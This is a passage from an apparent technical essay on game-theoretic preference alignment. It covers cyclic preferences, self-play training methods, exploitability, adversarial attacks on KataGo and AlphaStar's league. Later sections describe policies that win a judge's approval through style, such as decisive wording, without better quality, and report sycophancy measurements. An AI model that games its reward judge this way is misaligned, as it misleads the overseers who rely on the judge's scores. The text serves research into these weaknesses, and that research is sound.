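In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin of the match between the other two, so the shares are equal only when the margins are equal. In the earlier table, where A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.6, the margins above one half are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The minimax winner therefore produces A and C 43% of the time each and B only 14%, even though B has a higher win rate than C.

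### What self-play guarantees

Swamy and colleagues prove that a minimax winner can be found by training one policy against itself instead of two against each other. If two policies start out identical and use the same update rule, each faces the same opponent. Because p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, they also get the same rewards, so they make the same update and remain identical. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), therefore trains a single policy on estimated on-policy win rates.

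Their main theorem concerns the average of all the policies that training passes through, π̄. It relies on *regret*, which is how much more the best fixed policy would have won against the same series of opponents. The policy being trained always scores ½ against itself, so after T steps

regret = max over π of [ V(π, π₁) + … + V(π, π_T) ] – T/2

Playing each past policy once is, on average, the same as playing their mixture T times, so the sum equals T · V(π, π̄). Dividing by T gives

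max over π of V(π, π̄) – ½ = regret / T

The left side is the average policy's exploitability, which is the best possible opponent's edge over it. With a suitable η, many learning rules, including the exponential update above, have regret that grows only with the square root of T, so the edge shrinks towards zero. If one response beats all others by a clear margin, the edge shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T.

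The cyclic example shows that the last policy can be easy to beat even when the average policy is not. On the exact loop, the policy's average over a lap is one third each of A, B and C, as is the average of the three mixtures in the table. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the standard regret bound limits the best opponent's edge over the average policy to little more than one percentage point in the long run. But the current policy spirals outward until it produces almost only A, and C then beats it nearly 90% of the time.

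Developers release one policy, usually the last. To release the average, they would have to store every past version and pick one at random for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues, who developed EGPO, call this prohibitive for large models. SPO's practical version also returns a single checkpoint, the one that does best on validation data, not the average. But with cyclic preferences, the choice of checkpoint depends on the opponent used in validation.

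Swamy and colleagues' experiments illustrate both the theorem and the gap it leaves. The researchers pooled three groups of imaginary raters to form a cycle like Condorcet's. SPO came very close to the minimax winner for a range of group sizes, while training on a learned reward model always ended with a policy that chose one option. They then trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with preferences that ran round a circle. Any final position lost to those in the slice just ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. During training, the robot's final position moved round in full circles. Averaged over the run, it covered every direction, as the minimax winner should, but only because the policy kept changing.

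When preferences were noisy but not cyclic, with verdicts flipped at random, SPO matched the reward model on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues attribute the worse results to the reward model averaging out noise across many comparisons, which SPO cannot do.

*Direct Nash Optimization*, by Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), scaled this approach up and replaced the reinforcement learning step with a few large rounds of regression, but it too guarantees convergence only on average. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7% to 33%. GPT-4 judged answers during training and supplied some of the training answers, so the gain is not evidence about how the method handles cycles.

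### Making the last policy settle

According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), existing algorithms either guarantee convergence only for the average, or add a penalty for moving away from the current policy. A penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model also helps. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, build this one into the game:

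V_β(π, μ) = V(π, μ) – β · KL(π, ref) + β · KL(μ, ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

The penalty stops the circling by pulling the policy's log-probabilities a fraction ηβ of the way back to the reference at each step. In the cyclic table with an even reference, a step multiplies the distance from the even mixture by about

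√( (1 – ηβ)² + 0.053 · η² )

At a learning rate of η = 1, this factor is 1.026 without a penalty, so the policy drifts outward. With β = 0.1 it is 0.93, and the policy spirals in. With β = 0.01 it is 1.017, so the penalty is too weak unless the trainer cuts η below about 0.37.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, also changes the opponent. The policy plays against a blend whose log-probabilities lie between its own and the reference's, instead of against its current self. Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy then approaches the equilibrium, with a KL distance of at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T steps. For β = 0.1, this bound guarantees a distance below 0.1 only after about 8,000 steps.

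The drawback is that the policy converges to the solution of a different game. Suppose the reference writes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium is about 39%, 27% and 34%, and C beats it 55% of the time. With β = 1, the equilibrium is 51%, 27% and 22%, and C beats it 60% of the time, slightly more often than C beats the reference.

An *extragradient* method counters the circling more directly. It takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then returns to its starting point and uses those win rates for the real update, so the policy responds to where its opponent is about to be. In the cyclic table at η = 1, this lowers the factor from 1.026 to 0.974, and the policy spirals inward even without a penalty. EGPO, Zhou and colleagues' version, adds the drift penalty. Its error bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches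 a floor set by the noise in the win rates. Each update needs two rounds of sampling.

EGPO's guarantee does not transfer easily to language models. The theorem requires a learning rate below 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. With three responses and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.14, but for text N is so large that the limit is practically zero. The method also requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from everything the model could write. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

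*Optimistic* updating, a related method that needs less computation, predicts the opponent's next move from the last two sets of win rates. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that it brings the last policy to the equilibrium of the original game without a penalty. They assume an equilibrium in which every possible response has some probability. This assumption fails if even one response is clearly worse than the rest, and language models can write many such responses.

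Tiapkin and colleagues start from plain self-play and prove that its last policy converges if the drift penalty is strong enough. They leave open whether weaker penalties cause instability or only make the proof fail, but in their experiments on small games, the error of existing methods both rose and fell. Their *proximal-point* method adds a second penalty, for moving away from a recent copy of the policy. This turns one hard game into a series of easier ones, each starting from the solution to the previous one. In the practical version, Nash Prox, the copy is a slowly updated average of the model's parameters.

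| Method | What it changes | What converges | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | nothing beyond plain self-play | the average of all policies | storing past policies |
| Nash-MD | the opponent is partly the reference | the last policy, in the penalised game | sampling from a blend of two models |
| EGPO | a trial step before each update | the last policy, in the penalised game, up to a noise floor | two rounds of sampling per update |
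| Nash Prox | a second penalty, towards a recent copy | the last policy, in the penalised game | an extra copy of the model |

Most of these proofs use exact win rates, while a trainer sees only wins and losses. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that if a player sees only its own results, the average policy's error can shrink as t^(–1/2) over t rounds, but the best rate that holds with high probability for the last policy is t^(–1/4). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 100 rounds for the average policy and 10,000 for the last. If the player also sees its opponent's actions, the last policy can match the faster rate. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors, and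 notes that preference learning reveals the opponent's actions because both responses in a comparison are recorded. The result still applies to a fixed list of actions, and the error grows with the length of the list.

### Results with language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. Nash-MD with an opponent blended 12.5% towards the reference policy did best, beating plain self-play 59% of the time and a conventional RLHF model 60% of the time. They warn that the RLHF comparison is unfair because the two methods learned from different kinds of preference model. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but lost to the self-play policy in 79% of matches, which is good evidence that a fixed weak opponent is a poor choice for training.

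Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on safety-related prompts. EGPO beat the reference model about 77% of the time, against 73% for Nash-MD, and won more than half its matches against every other method. The researchers also report non-transitive behaviour in their judge. Another method, MPO, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beat Nash-MD about 53% of the time. If this isn't chance, it is a narrow failure of strong stochastic transitivity, but it is not a cycle, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference. All seven models in their table can be ranked so that each beats every model below it.

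With a 4-billion-parameter model, Tiapkin and colleagues' Nash Prox won 56% of matches against Online IPO, a form of plain self-play, and 53% against Online DPO. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each setting would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours with existing code. Online DPO isn't designed to solve a preference game and diverged in their artificial one, but with the 4-billion-parameter model it beat Online IPO in 53% of matches. If cycles had been an important obstacle in this task, one would expect Online IPO to have won more often than Online DPO.

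All three experiments average win rates over many prompts, which hides cycles on individual prompts. None of them tests whether the final policy holds a balanced mixture on prompts where the judge's preferences are cyclic. The gains are real, but they could just as well come from steadier training.

### Building cycles into the preference model

Other researchers change the model of preferences instead of the training dynamics. Two methods from 2026 build on the General Preference Model, which represents a response as a point on one or more circles. With a single circle, the log-odds that i beats j are

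λ · sin(angle of i – angle of j)

Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart, with λ = 2.54, reproduces the cyclic table exactly. The model processes each response once and calculates every match from the angles, so it avoids the growing number of comparisons that a judge needs.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use three circles, which they describe as roughly separate aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and fluency. On each circle, they average a response's scores against the other responses in its group, then standardise the averages. The advantage is a weighted sum of these values over the circles. If one aspect comes to account for a larger share of the variation than it did at the start, a controller reduces its weight and strengthens the drift penalty.

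Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. The gain probably has little to do with cycles. One circle is enough to represent a cycle, but the method scored only 44.2% with one circle. With two other training algorithms, the General Preference Model gave lower length-corrected win rates than Bradley-Terry at both model sizes tested. The gain seems to come from keeping several aspects of quality separate, so that no single one dominates. The method also doesn't stop a policy from cycling. In a group with five copies of A, three of B and two of C, C still gets the highest averaged score, just as it has the highest win rate. Umer and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for the controller and say that poor settings could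 make it oscillate.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a limit of the circles. Suppose a response D beats A, B and C, which themselves form a cycle. On a single circle, D beats only the responses in the half-circle behind it, and three responses that form a cycle never fit into one half. More circles help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number, some cycle leaves no room for a D that beats all its members. Their model therefore adds an ordinary rating:

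log-odds of i over j = rating of i – rating of j + cyclic term

In the example, the cyclic term never exceeds 2.54, so D wins every match if its rating is more than 2.54 above the others.

The measured benefit is small. On RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses, the new model scored 57.6% against 56.4% for the best alternative at 2 billion parameters, and 71.0% against 70.1% at 8 billion. Removing components of the new model sometimes raised accuracy by half a point, so differences this small may be noise. The two terms are also less separate than the theory requires. The theory assumes that the points on the circle average out to its centre, but Huang and colleagues report that in practice they don't, so the cyclic term probably absorbs part of the ranking.

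They introduce the cyclic term gradually during training. The first round uses ratings alone, at double weight, and later rounds move towards the full model. With the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 43.0% to 44.75%. The proof again covers only the average policy over many rounds, while the experiments ran for three rounds. By the third round, the cyclic term had 42% of its final weight, so the policy never trained on the full cyclic preferences.

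### A mixture or a single best answer

Researchers also disagree about what training should aim for when preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues favor the mixture, called the minimax winner, because a cycle may accurately describe a population whose members disagree. Any single answer would then lose to some alternative that most people prefer. The minimax winner does not lose to any alternative on average, and it requires no assumption about latent strengths.

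Munos and colleagues also argue that the minimax winner is more stable than a policy that maximises a learned reward. In their example, three types of people create a cycle among three answers. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model rates one answer slightly above the others, and a policy that maximises the reward writes only that answer. A small change in the population can then switch the policy's whole output to another. The minimax winner changes gradually with the population, and in this example its shares are also 30%, 35% and 35%.

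The case for one best answer rests on the premise that cycles are mostly mistakes, which also underlies methods such as Liu and colleagues' deletion of contradictory verdicts. If C's wins over A are errors, a policy that writes C a third of the time produces bad answers by design. Each user also sees one response, not the mixture, and whichever answer the even mixture in the cyclic table produces, another would beat it nine times in ten. If the cycle is genuine, however, the choice of winner depends on an arbitrary decision about which preference to ignore.

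The mixture is also less fair to minorities than its supporters suggest. Swamy and colleagues describe two answers that each suit half the population, where a slight error in a reward model leads the policy to write only one. But when two answers are exactly tied, every mixture of them is a minimax winner, including one that never writes the second. If 51% prefer the first, the minimax winner always writes the first. The drift penalty preserves variety here better than the minimax principle does. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the answer with 51% support gets about 52% of the output.

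*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) generalizes the objection. It considers games whose payoff is any function of the win probability. With a broad class of these functions, the policy always selects a response that beats all others if one exists. Otherwise, it stays within the smallest set of responses that each beat every response outside the set. But no smooth function makes each response's share of the output exactly match its share of support. The paper also warns that some preference models in use don't guarantee the symmetry between p(i,j) and p(j,i) that the result about the smallest set requires. A judge with position bias breaks this symmetry too.

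The minimax winner isn't always stable either. Let A beat B and B beat C with probability 0.8, as before, but make A and C almost even. If C beats A 49% of the time, A beats both B and C, and the minimax winner writes only A. If C beats A 51% of the time, the minimax winner writes A and C 49% of the time each. A two-point change in one win probability, far too small for a trainer to measure on a single prompt, raises C's share of the output from zero to about half. But always writing A would then lose to C only 51% of the time, so ignoring such a weak cycle lowers the worst-case win rate by one percentage point. In the original cyclic table, ignoring the cycle would lower it by 40 points.

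## When a self-play winner can still be beaten

A policy that always writes A in the cyclic table can look like a success. Suppose training has moved it there from always writing B. The new policy beats the old one 90% of the time, and the old one was the only opponent it had to beat. But a policy that always writes C would beat it 90% of the time. A policy's *exploitability* is how far above one half the best possible opponent's win rate against it lies:

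exploitability of π = max over μ of V(μ, π) – ½

For the policy that always writes A, this is 0.9 – 0.5 = 0.4. Since a mixture never does better than its best member, exploitability is the highest on-policy win rate of any response, minus one half. For the earlier policy that writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, C's win rate of 0.58 gives an exploitability of 0.08. The even mixture, which is the minimax winner here, has an exploitability of zero.

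Many papers instead report the *duality gap*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the sum of both players' exploitability. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to a single language model that plays both sides. In that case, without a drift penalty, the gap is twice the model's exploitability.

A policy can be exploitable without any cycle. In the ordered table, a policy that always writes B has an exploitability of 0.1 because A is better. Showing a cycle requires a third player that loses to the policy but beats the policy's challenger.

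### Why a high rating gives no guarantee

A rating averages over the opponents a policy has met. If 98% of them write B and 2% write C, the policy that always writes A wins 88.4% of its matches, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 350 points, but its exploitability is still 0.4. If a policy wins a share w of its matches, an opponent that accounts for a share ε of them can beat it at most (1 – w)/ε of the time. For a policy that wins 95% of its matches, an opponent it met in 10% of them can win at most half of their games, while an opponent it met in 5% of them, or never met, could win every game.

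In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) shows that the choice of summary can change which agent ranks first. He trained agents by self-play on Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands, and ran a round robin among 50 of them. The agent that won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten, because large wins over weak opponents can outweigh narrow losses to strong ones. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided every pairing. Each pair played at least 500 games, but chance could still have reversed the result between nearly equal agents, so some of these cycles may not be real.

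### The Go programs that lost to weak players

The clearest evidence that a self-play winner can be beaten comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest public Go program of its time, learned by playing itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary only to beat it. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and the adversary trained first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo.

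The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which learned to lure KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, already a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least about 0.46 at the first setting and 0.22 at the second.

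Most amateurs can beat either adversary, the adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so the results form a cycle rather than a ranking by strength. The adversaries could query KataGo's network freely during training, which ordinary opponents cannot do. But human experts learned the ring strategy and, without computer help, used it to beat several Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended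 program.

| Defence | search steps per move | new adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, since the original adversary had won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo at 4,096 search steps. The 42% in the table is below one half, so it does not by itself show that the program is exploitable at that setting. But all the defended programs remained beatable at some superhuman or near-superhuman setting, mostly by variants of the ring attack that humans find easy to handle. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary trained with less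 than 5% of the program's compute won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps.

Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any fixed attack took little compute, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. With the network design ruled out as the cause of the vulnerability, they suspect self-play itself. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so training does little to correct it.

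### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had already built a training method around this problem for StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which many tactics have counters. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, which trained in a *league* of current and past players. The league had three kinds of learner:

- *Main agents* were the players that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against all past players, and 15% against opponents they had forgotten how to beat and past exploiters.
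- *Main exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents.
- *League exploiters* trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat.

Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. After a main exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, the league stored a copy of it and reset it to its starting point, a policy that imitated human play. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 players.

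A policy that trains against its past versions can still get stuck on a beatable strategy if it plays them all equally often. Suppose a policy in the cyclic table now writes only A, and its pool contains one past version that wrote A and one that wrote B. Against an even mix of the two, A has a win rate of 0.7 and C only 0.5, so training keeps the policy on A. AlphaStar's main agents instead chose a past opponent more often the more often it beat them. If the probability of choosing an opponent is proportional to its win rate, the policy meets the old A five times as often as the old B. C's win rate is then 0.77 and A's is 0.57, so training favours C, provided the policy ever tries it.

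In a simplified version of the game, plain self-play earned an Elo rating of 1519, almost the same as the 1540 for a mix of self-play and past opponents. These ratings barely reflected how much plain self-play forgot about beating its own past versions. Its lowest win rate against them averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that used past opponents. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1824 and made the league as a whole harder to exploit.

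AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played them anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how well it would withstand opponents who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. Its league also took a lot of computation, and training against a smaller pool of opponents does not always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in a card game, training against the current policy did slightly better than training against past checkpoints on a limited budget. Playing old checkpoints used up games on mistakes that the policy had already learned to punish.

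### The spinning-top account

If cycles become rare among strong players, a good enough policy may not need a league. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy have this structure. The top's height represents overall strength, and its width represents the amount of cycling at that strength. It is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle because many mediocre styles beat some opponents and lose to others.

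Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can signal n bits through its moves before the result is decided. Each of 2ⁿ strategies can then use its opening moves to announce its own number, read the opponent's, and look up in a fixed table which of them should win. The designated loser then loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, players can signal about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the middle of the skill range because they are neither strong nor trying to lose every game.

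They looked for the shape in practice by sampling about 1,000 search-based players in each of several games. They found the minimax winner for the table of results, removed the players it used as a cluster, and repeated this with the remaining players. The clusters were largest at middling strength. In simulated learning on these tables, small populations kept cycling, but almost all populations above a critical size reached the strongest players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023) later found similar shapes in human games of chess and Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

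The proof shows that cycles exist, but the evidence that they are concentrated in the middle comes from the samples. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may not cover all strategies evenly. Most of their players came from two search algorithms, which would be unlikely to produce anything like the Go adversary. Sampling more players of medium strength could also produce larger clusters in the middle.

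Wang and colleagues present their adversary as evidence against the account, since KataGo is superhuman and still part of a cycle. The account can still be right if KataGo is far from perfect play. A perfect player has zero exploitability by definition, so the top must narrow eventually. But being better than every human does not show that a program has reached the narrow part, so the account gives little reason to think that any particular policy is hard to exploit.

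Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, give a different reason why cycles are rare: competitors in a population tend to be similar. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart on the General Preference Model's circle, their log-odds form the cyclic table. If neighbours are only 10 degrees apart, the log-odds are 0.44 for A over B, 0.44 for B over C and 0.87 for A over C, which is almost exactly the sum a Bradley-Terry model requires. When small changes in a competitor cause only small changes in its results, any short stretch of the circle looks like a ranking. A policy can therefore have a near-perfect ranking among its own responses and still lose to a response from the far side of the circle.

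### What carries over to judged responses

Go players react to each other, and the adversary won by provoking mistakes. Two responses to a prompt are already complete when the judge reads them, so neither can cause mistakes in the other. A response from outside the policy can win because it is better, because the judge's preferences form a cycle, or because it exploits a weakness in the judge. The closer parallel with Go is that training lacks unfamiliar opponents in both cases.

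All the responses in a group come from the same policy, so their matches estimate win rates only for responses the policy already generates. If the policy generates a winning response once in a million samples, that response will appear in about one in 125,000 groups of eight for the same prompt. Learning from other prompts may make the response more likely, but wins within a group do not reveal that it is missing. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a method that learns only from its own samples may take exponentially many rounds to find a strong response when the reference policy rarely generates it and the drift penalty is weak.

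A guarantee therefore depends on how well the sampled responses cover the alternatives. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) bounds the duality gap of its method by 5εC, where ε measures the error in the estimated preferences and C is larger when coverage is worse. With ε = 0.001 and C = 10, the gap is at most 0.05, so exploitability is at most 0.025. This bound requires about 300 samples for the prompt. With the same ε and C = 1,000, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

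Adding outside opponents makes matches more varied but also changes what training rewards. For the policy that writes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, C has the highest on-policy win rate. If half of all matches are instead against an outside model that always writes B, the average win rates become 0.72 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.34 for C, so training favours A. Training against past checkpoints rewards beating earlier versions of the policy, and training against a pool of other models, as in Elo-Evolve, rewards beating those models. Trained challengers come closest to measuring the worst case, but only for the weaknesses they find.

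Ananda Kumar measured this trade-off. One of his five training recipes drew at least 40% of opponents from a fixed set of outsiders instead of the agent's past versions. Agents trained this way were the hardest to beat for all four outside opponents he tested, but they finished 17.7th on average in a playoff among 20 trained agents. Two of the outside opponents, a random player and a rule-based bot, had been in the training pool. The other two were language models that the agents had not faced in training, so the gain extended to unfamiliar opponents.

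### Measurements in language models

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured exploitability directly in a version of matching pennies. One player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. For each prompt, the opponent chose its best move using half of a model's replies and was tested against the other half. Against six models, this opponent earned 16% to 56% more than it would have at equilibrium. When the models had access to a randomiser, the gain fell to between –1.5% and 14%, and for two of them it was not clearly different from zero. Much of the weakness therefore came from difficulty choosing at random. This matters because the minimax winner may have to be a mixture, although sampling responses to an open-ended prompt is a different task from picking one of two moves.

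For judged responses too, it is important to test an opponent on different replies from those used to choose it. Suppose 100 outside responses are all as good as the policy's, and each plays ten matches. There is a 66% chance that at least one wins nine or more, which would suggest an exploitability of about 0.4 when the true value is zero. Testing the chosen response in new matches would correct the estimate.

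In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a language model trained with GRPO played a hiding and seeking game. Between 100 and 600 updates, its average payoff as seeker rose from 29.6 to 38.3 against a simple opponent that repeats winning choices and changes losing ones. It lost to GPT-5.4 at every checkpoint, and its average loss as hider grew from 7.3 to 17.5. So a model can improve against one opponent while steadily losing to another. The results do not show that training created the weakness, because each figure comes from only 20 matches and the model was not tested before training.

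Other studies compare ways of choosing opponents. *MARSHAL* (2025) found that language models trained against fixed expert players overfitted to them and generalised worse to new games than models trained by self-play. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models became more robust when their challengers trained alongside them than when the challengers were frozen. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained language models against a pool of others on mathematics problems. Four rules for choosing opponents gave accuracies between 0.861 and 0.878, compared with 0.857 for a single model. However, the runs differed in length, and accuracy does not measure exploitability.

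The nearest result for judged text comes from Munos and colleagues. Their policy trained only against its starting model lost 79% of its matches to the self-play policy, so the losing policy's exploitability was at least 0.29 by their judge. This doesn't show how exploitable the self-play policy is, and it may simply have written better summaries.

A stricter test would follow the method used in Go. A trainer would freeze the final policy, train a challenger to beat it under the same judge, and measure the challenger's win rate on new prompts. The challenger would then play an earlier checkpoint that the final policy beats. If the challenger beats both, it is probably just a better policy. If it beats the final policy but loses to the checkpoint, the three form a cycle, and a higher rating for the final policy would not have revealed the weakness.

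## When matches reward style instead of quality

A policy with zero exploitability can still write bad answers, because exploitability is measured by wins under the judge used to train the policy. The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but only the judge's preference determines which of two essays wins. An essay can therefore win by being better or by having a feature that the judge favours for another reason. A *style exploit* is a feature of form, such as length or a confident tone, that wins matches without making the response better.

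### Quality plus style

Suppose response i has quality q(i) and an amount of style z(i), and the judge gives style a weight w:

log-odds of i over j = (q(i) – q(j)) + w · (z(i) – z(j))

This is a Bradley-Terry model with strengths q + w · z. The preferences have a clear order, ratings fit them perfectly, and the minimax winner writes the response with the highest q + w · z. Tests for cycles or exploitability would not detect a problem.

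If two responses have the same emphatic tone, the style terms cancel when they are compared. This gives comparison no advantage over single scores, because subtracting the group mean also removes any style the whole group shares. In both cases, style differences within the group remain and drive the update.

Matches between a policy's own responses also never stop rewarding extra style. A policy matched against a fixed opponent gains little from more style once it wins nearly every match. But when its responses are matched against each other, one with a lead of 0.5 over the rest of its group still wins 62% of matches, however emphatic the whole group has become.

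Collecting more matches does not correct a bias toward style. Suppose one response leads another by 0.5 in quality but trails it by 0.8 in weighted style. A single verdict favours the better response 43% of the time, but only because verdicts are noisy. A majority of 101 independent verdicts averages out much of that noise and favours the better response only about 7% of the time.

How much of the signal comes from style depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If quality and style are unrelated, their variances add up:

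style's share = (spread of weighted style)² / ((spread of quality)² + (spread of weighted style)²)

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and weighted style has one of 0.5, style accounts for 20% of the variance in strength. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2 and that of style stays at 0.5, style's share rises to 86%. When both are normally distributed, the stronger response also has higher quality in 85% of pairs in the first case, but in only 62% in the second. The spread of quality probably does fall during training, since ArenaRL found that responses grow more alike as a policy improves. The spread of style may shrink too, once every response has the winning style, so the 86% is only an illustration.

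A judge's taste for style does not by itself make responses worse. With strengths as rewards, a small step of the exponential update changes average quality in proportion to the covariance between quality and strength. That covariance is negative only if the correlation between quality and weighted style is below

–(spread of quality) / (spread of weighted style)

When the spread of quality is 1 and the spread of style is 0.5, the threshold is –2. No correlation can be that low, so quality must rise. If the spread of quality later shrinks to 0.2, the threshold becomes –0.4. Suppose the correlation is –0.5 because a confident tone tends to displace warranted caveats. Quality would then rise early in training and fall later, while the judge would prefer each new version of the policy to the last.

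### A tournament of moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They extracted moral dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that, in each of 156 dilemmas, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. They asked for arguments about each dilemma based on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, which gave 780 prompts.

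The policy, a Gemma 4 model with 4.5 billion effective parameters, wrote eight arguments for each prompt and judged all 28 pairs itself, in both orders. If the verdict changed when the order was swapped, the pair counted as a tie. A Bradley-Terry model with an extra parameter for ties converted the verdicts into a strength for each argument, and a penalty discouraged arguments longer than the group's average. The trainer subtracted the mean reward of the other seven arguments from each argument's reward and did not divide by the standard deviation. This design avoids most of the problems with noise, opponents and position bias.

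The untrained judge agreed fairly well with people. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it gave the same clear verdict whichever argument came first about two-thirds of the time, and 78.5% of those verdicts matched the human ratings. Agreement was 93.3% when people strongly preferred one argument, but 55.0% when the ratings were close. A training group is likely to contain many close pairs, because the same policy generates all the responses.

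Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, the policy's use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, or 0.26 standard deviations after correcting for length. The reward favoured these words more than any other feature of wording. "Because" and "even if" became rarer, and "thus" became more common. The shift in style was similar under all five ethical theories, and Kantian vocabulary even declined in the Kantian arguments. The policy had therefore learned to sound decisive in much the same way under every theory.

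De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on other tasks.

| Measure | before training | after training |
|---|---|---|
| choice changes when two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| model sides with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

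Training made the model more consistent and more direct, but hardly changed its sycophancy (siding with whoever tells the story) and slightly worsened its understanding of fables. Consistency could also be improved without training. Four examples in the prompt reduced the untrained model's order-dependent choices to 2.1%, although they also made it accept the user's framing far more often. Training made the model less consistent as a judge of human arguments, raising its presentation flips from 29.9% to 38.5%.

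The 95% interval for the drop on fables runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points. It reflects the choice of fables but not variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run. The reward may not be the only cause of the drop. In the main run, policy-gradient updates applied only to the visible answers. A second run, which also trained the model's private reasoning, recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points. It was as consistent as the main run but more sycophantic.

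No run used single scores or an independent judge, so the experiment does not show that matches caused the change in style. Nobody rated the trained model's arguments, so their quality may have improved. The experiment does show that a reward can be consistent with human judgements of argument quality and fail to improve moral judgement, which was a different target.

### The same judge with one solution or two

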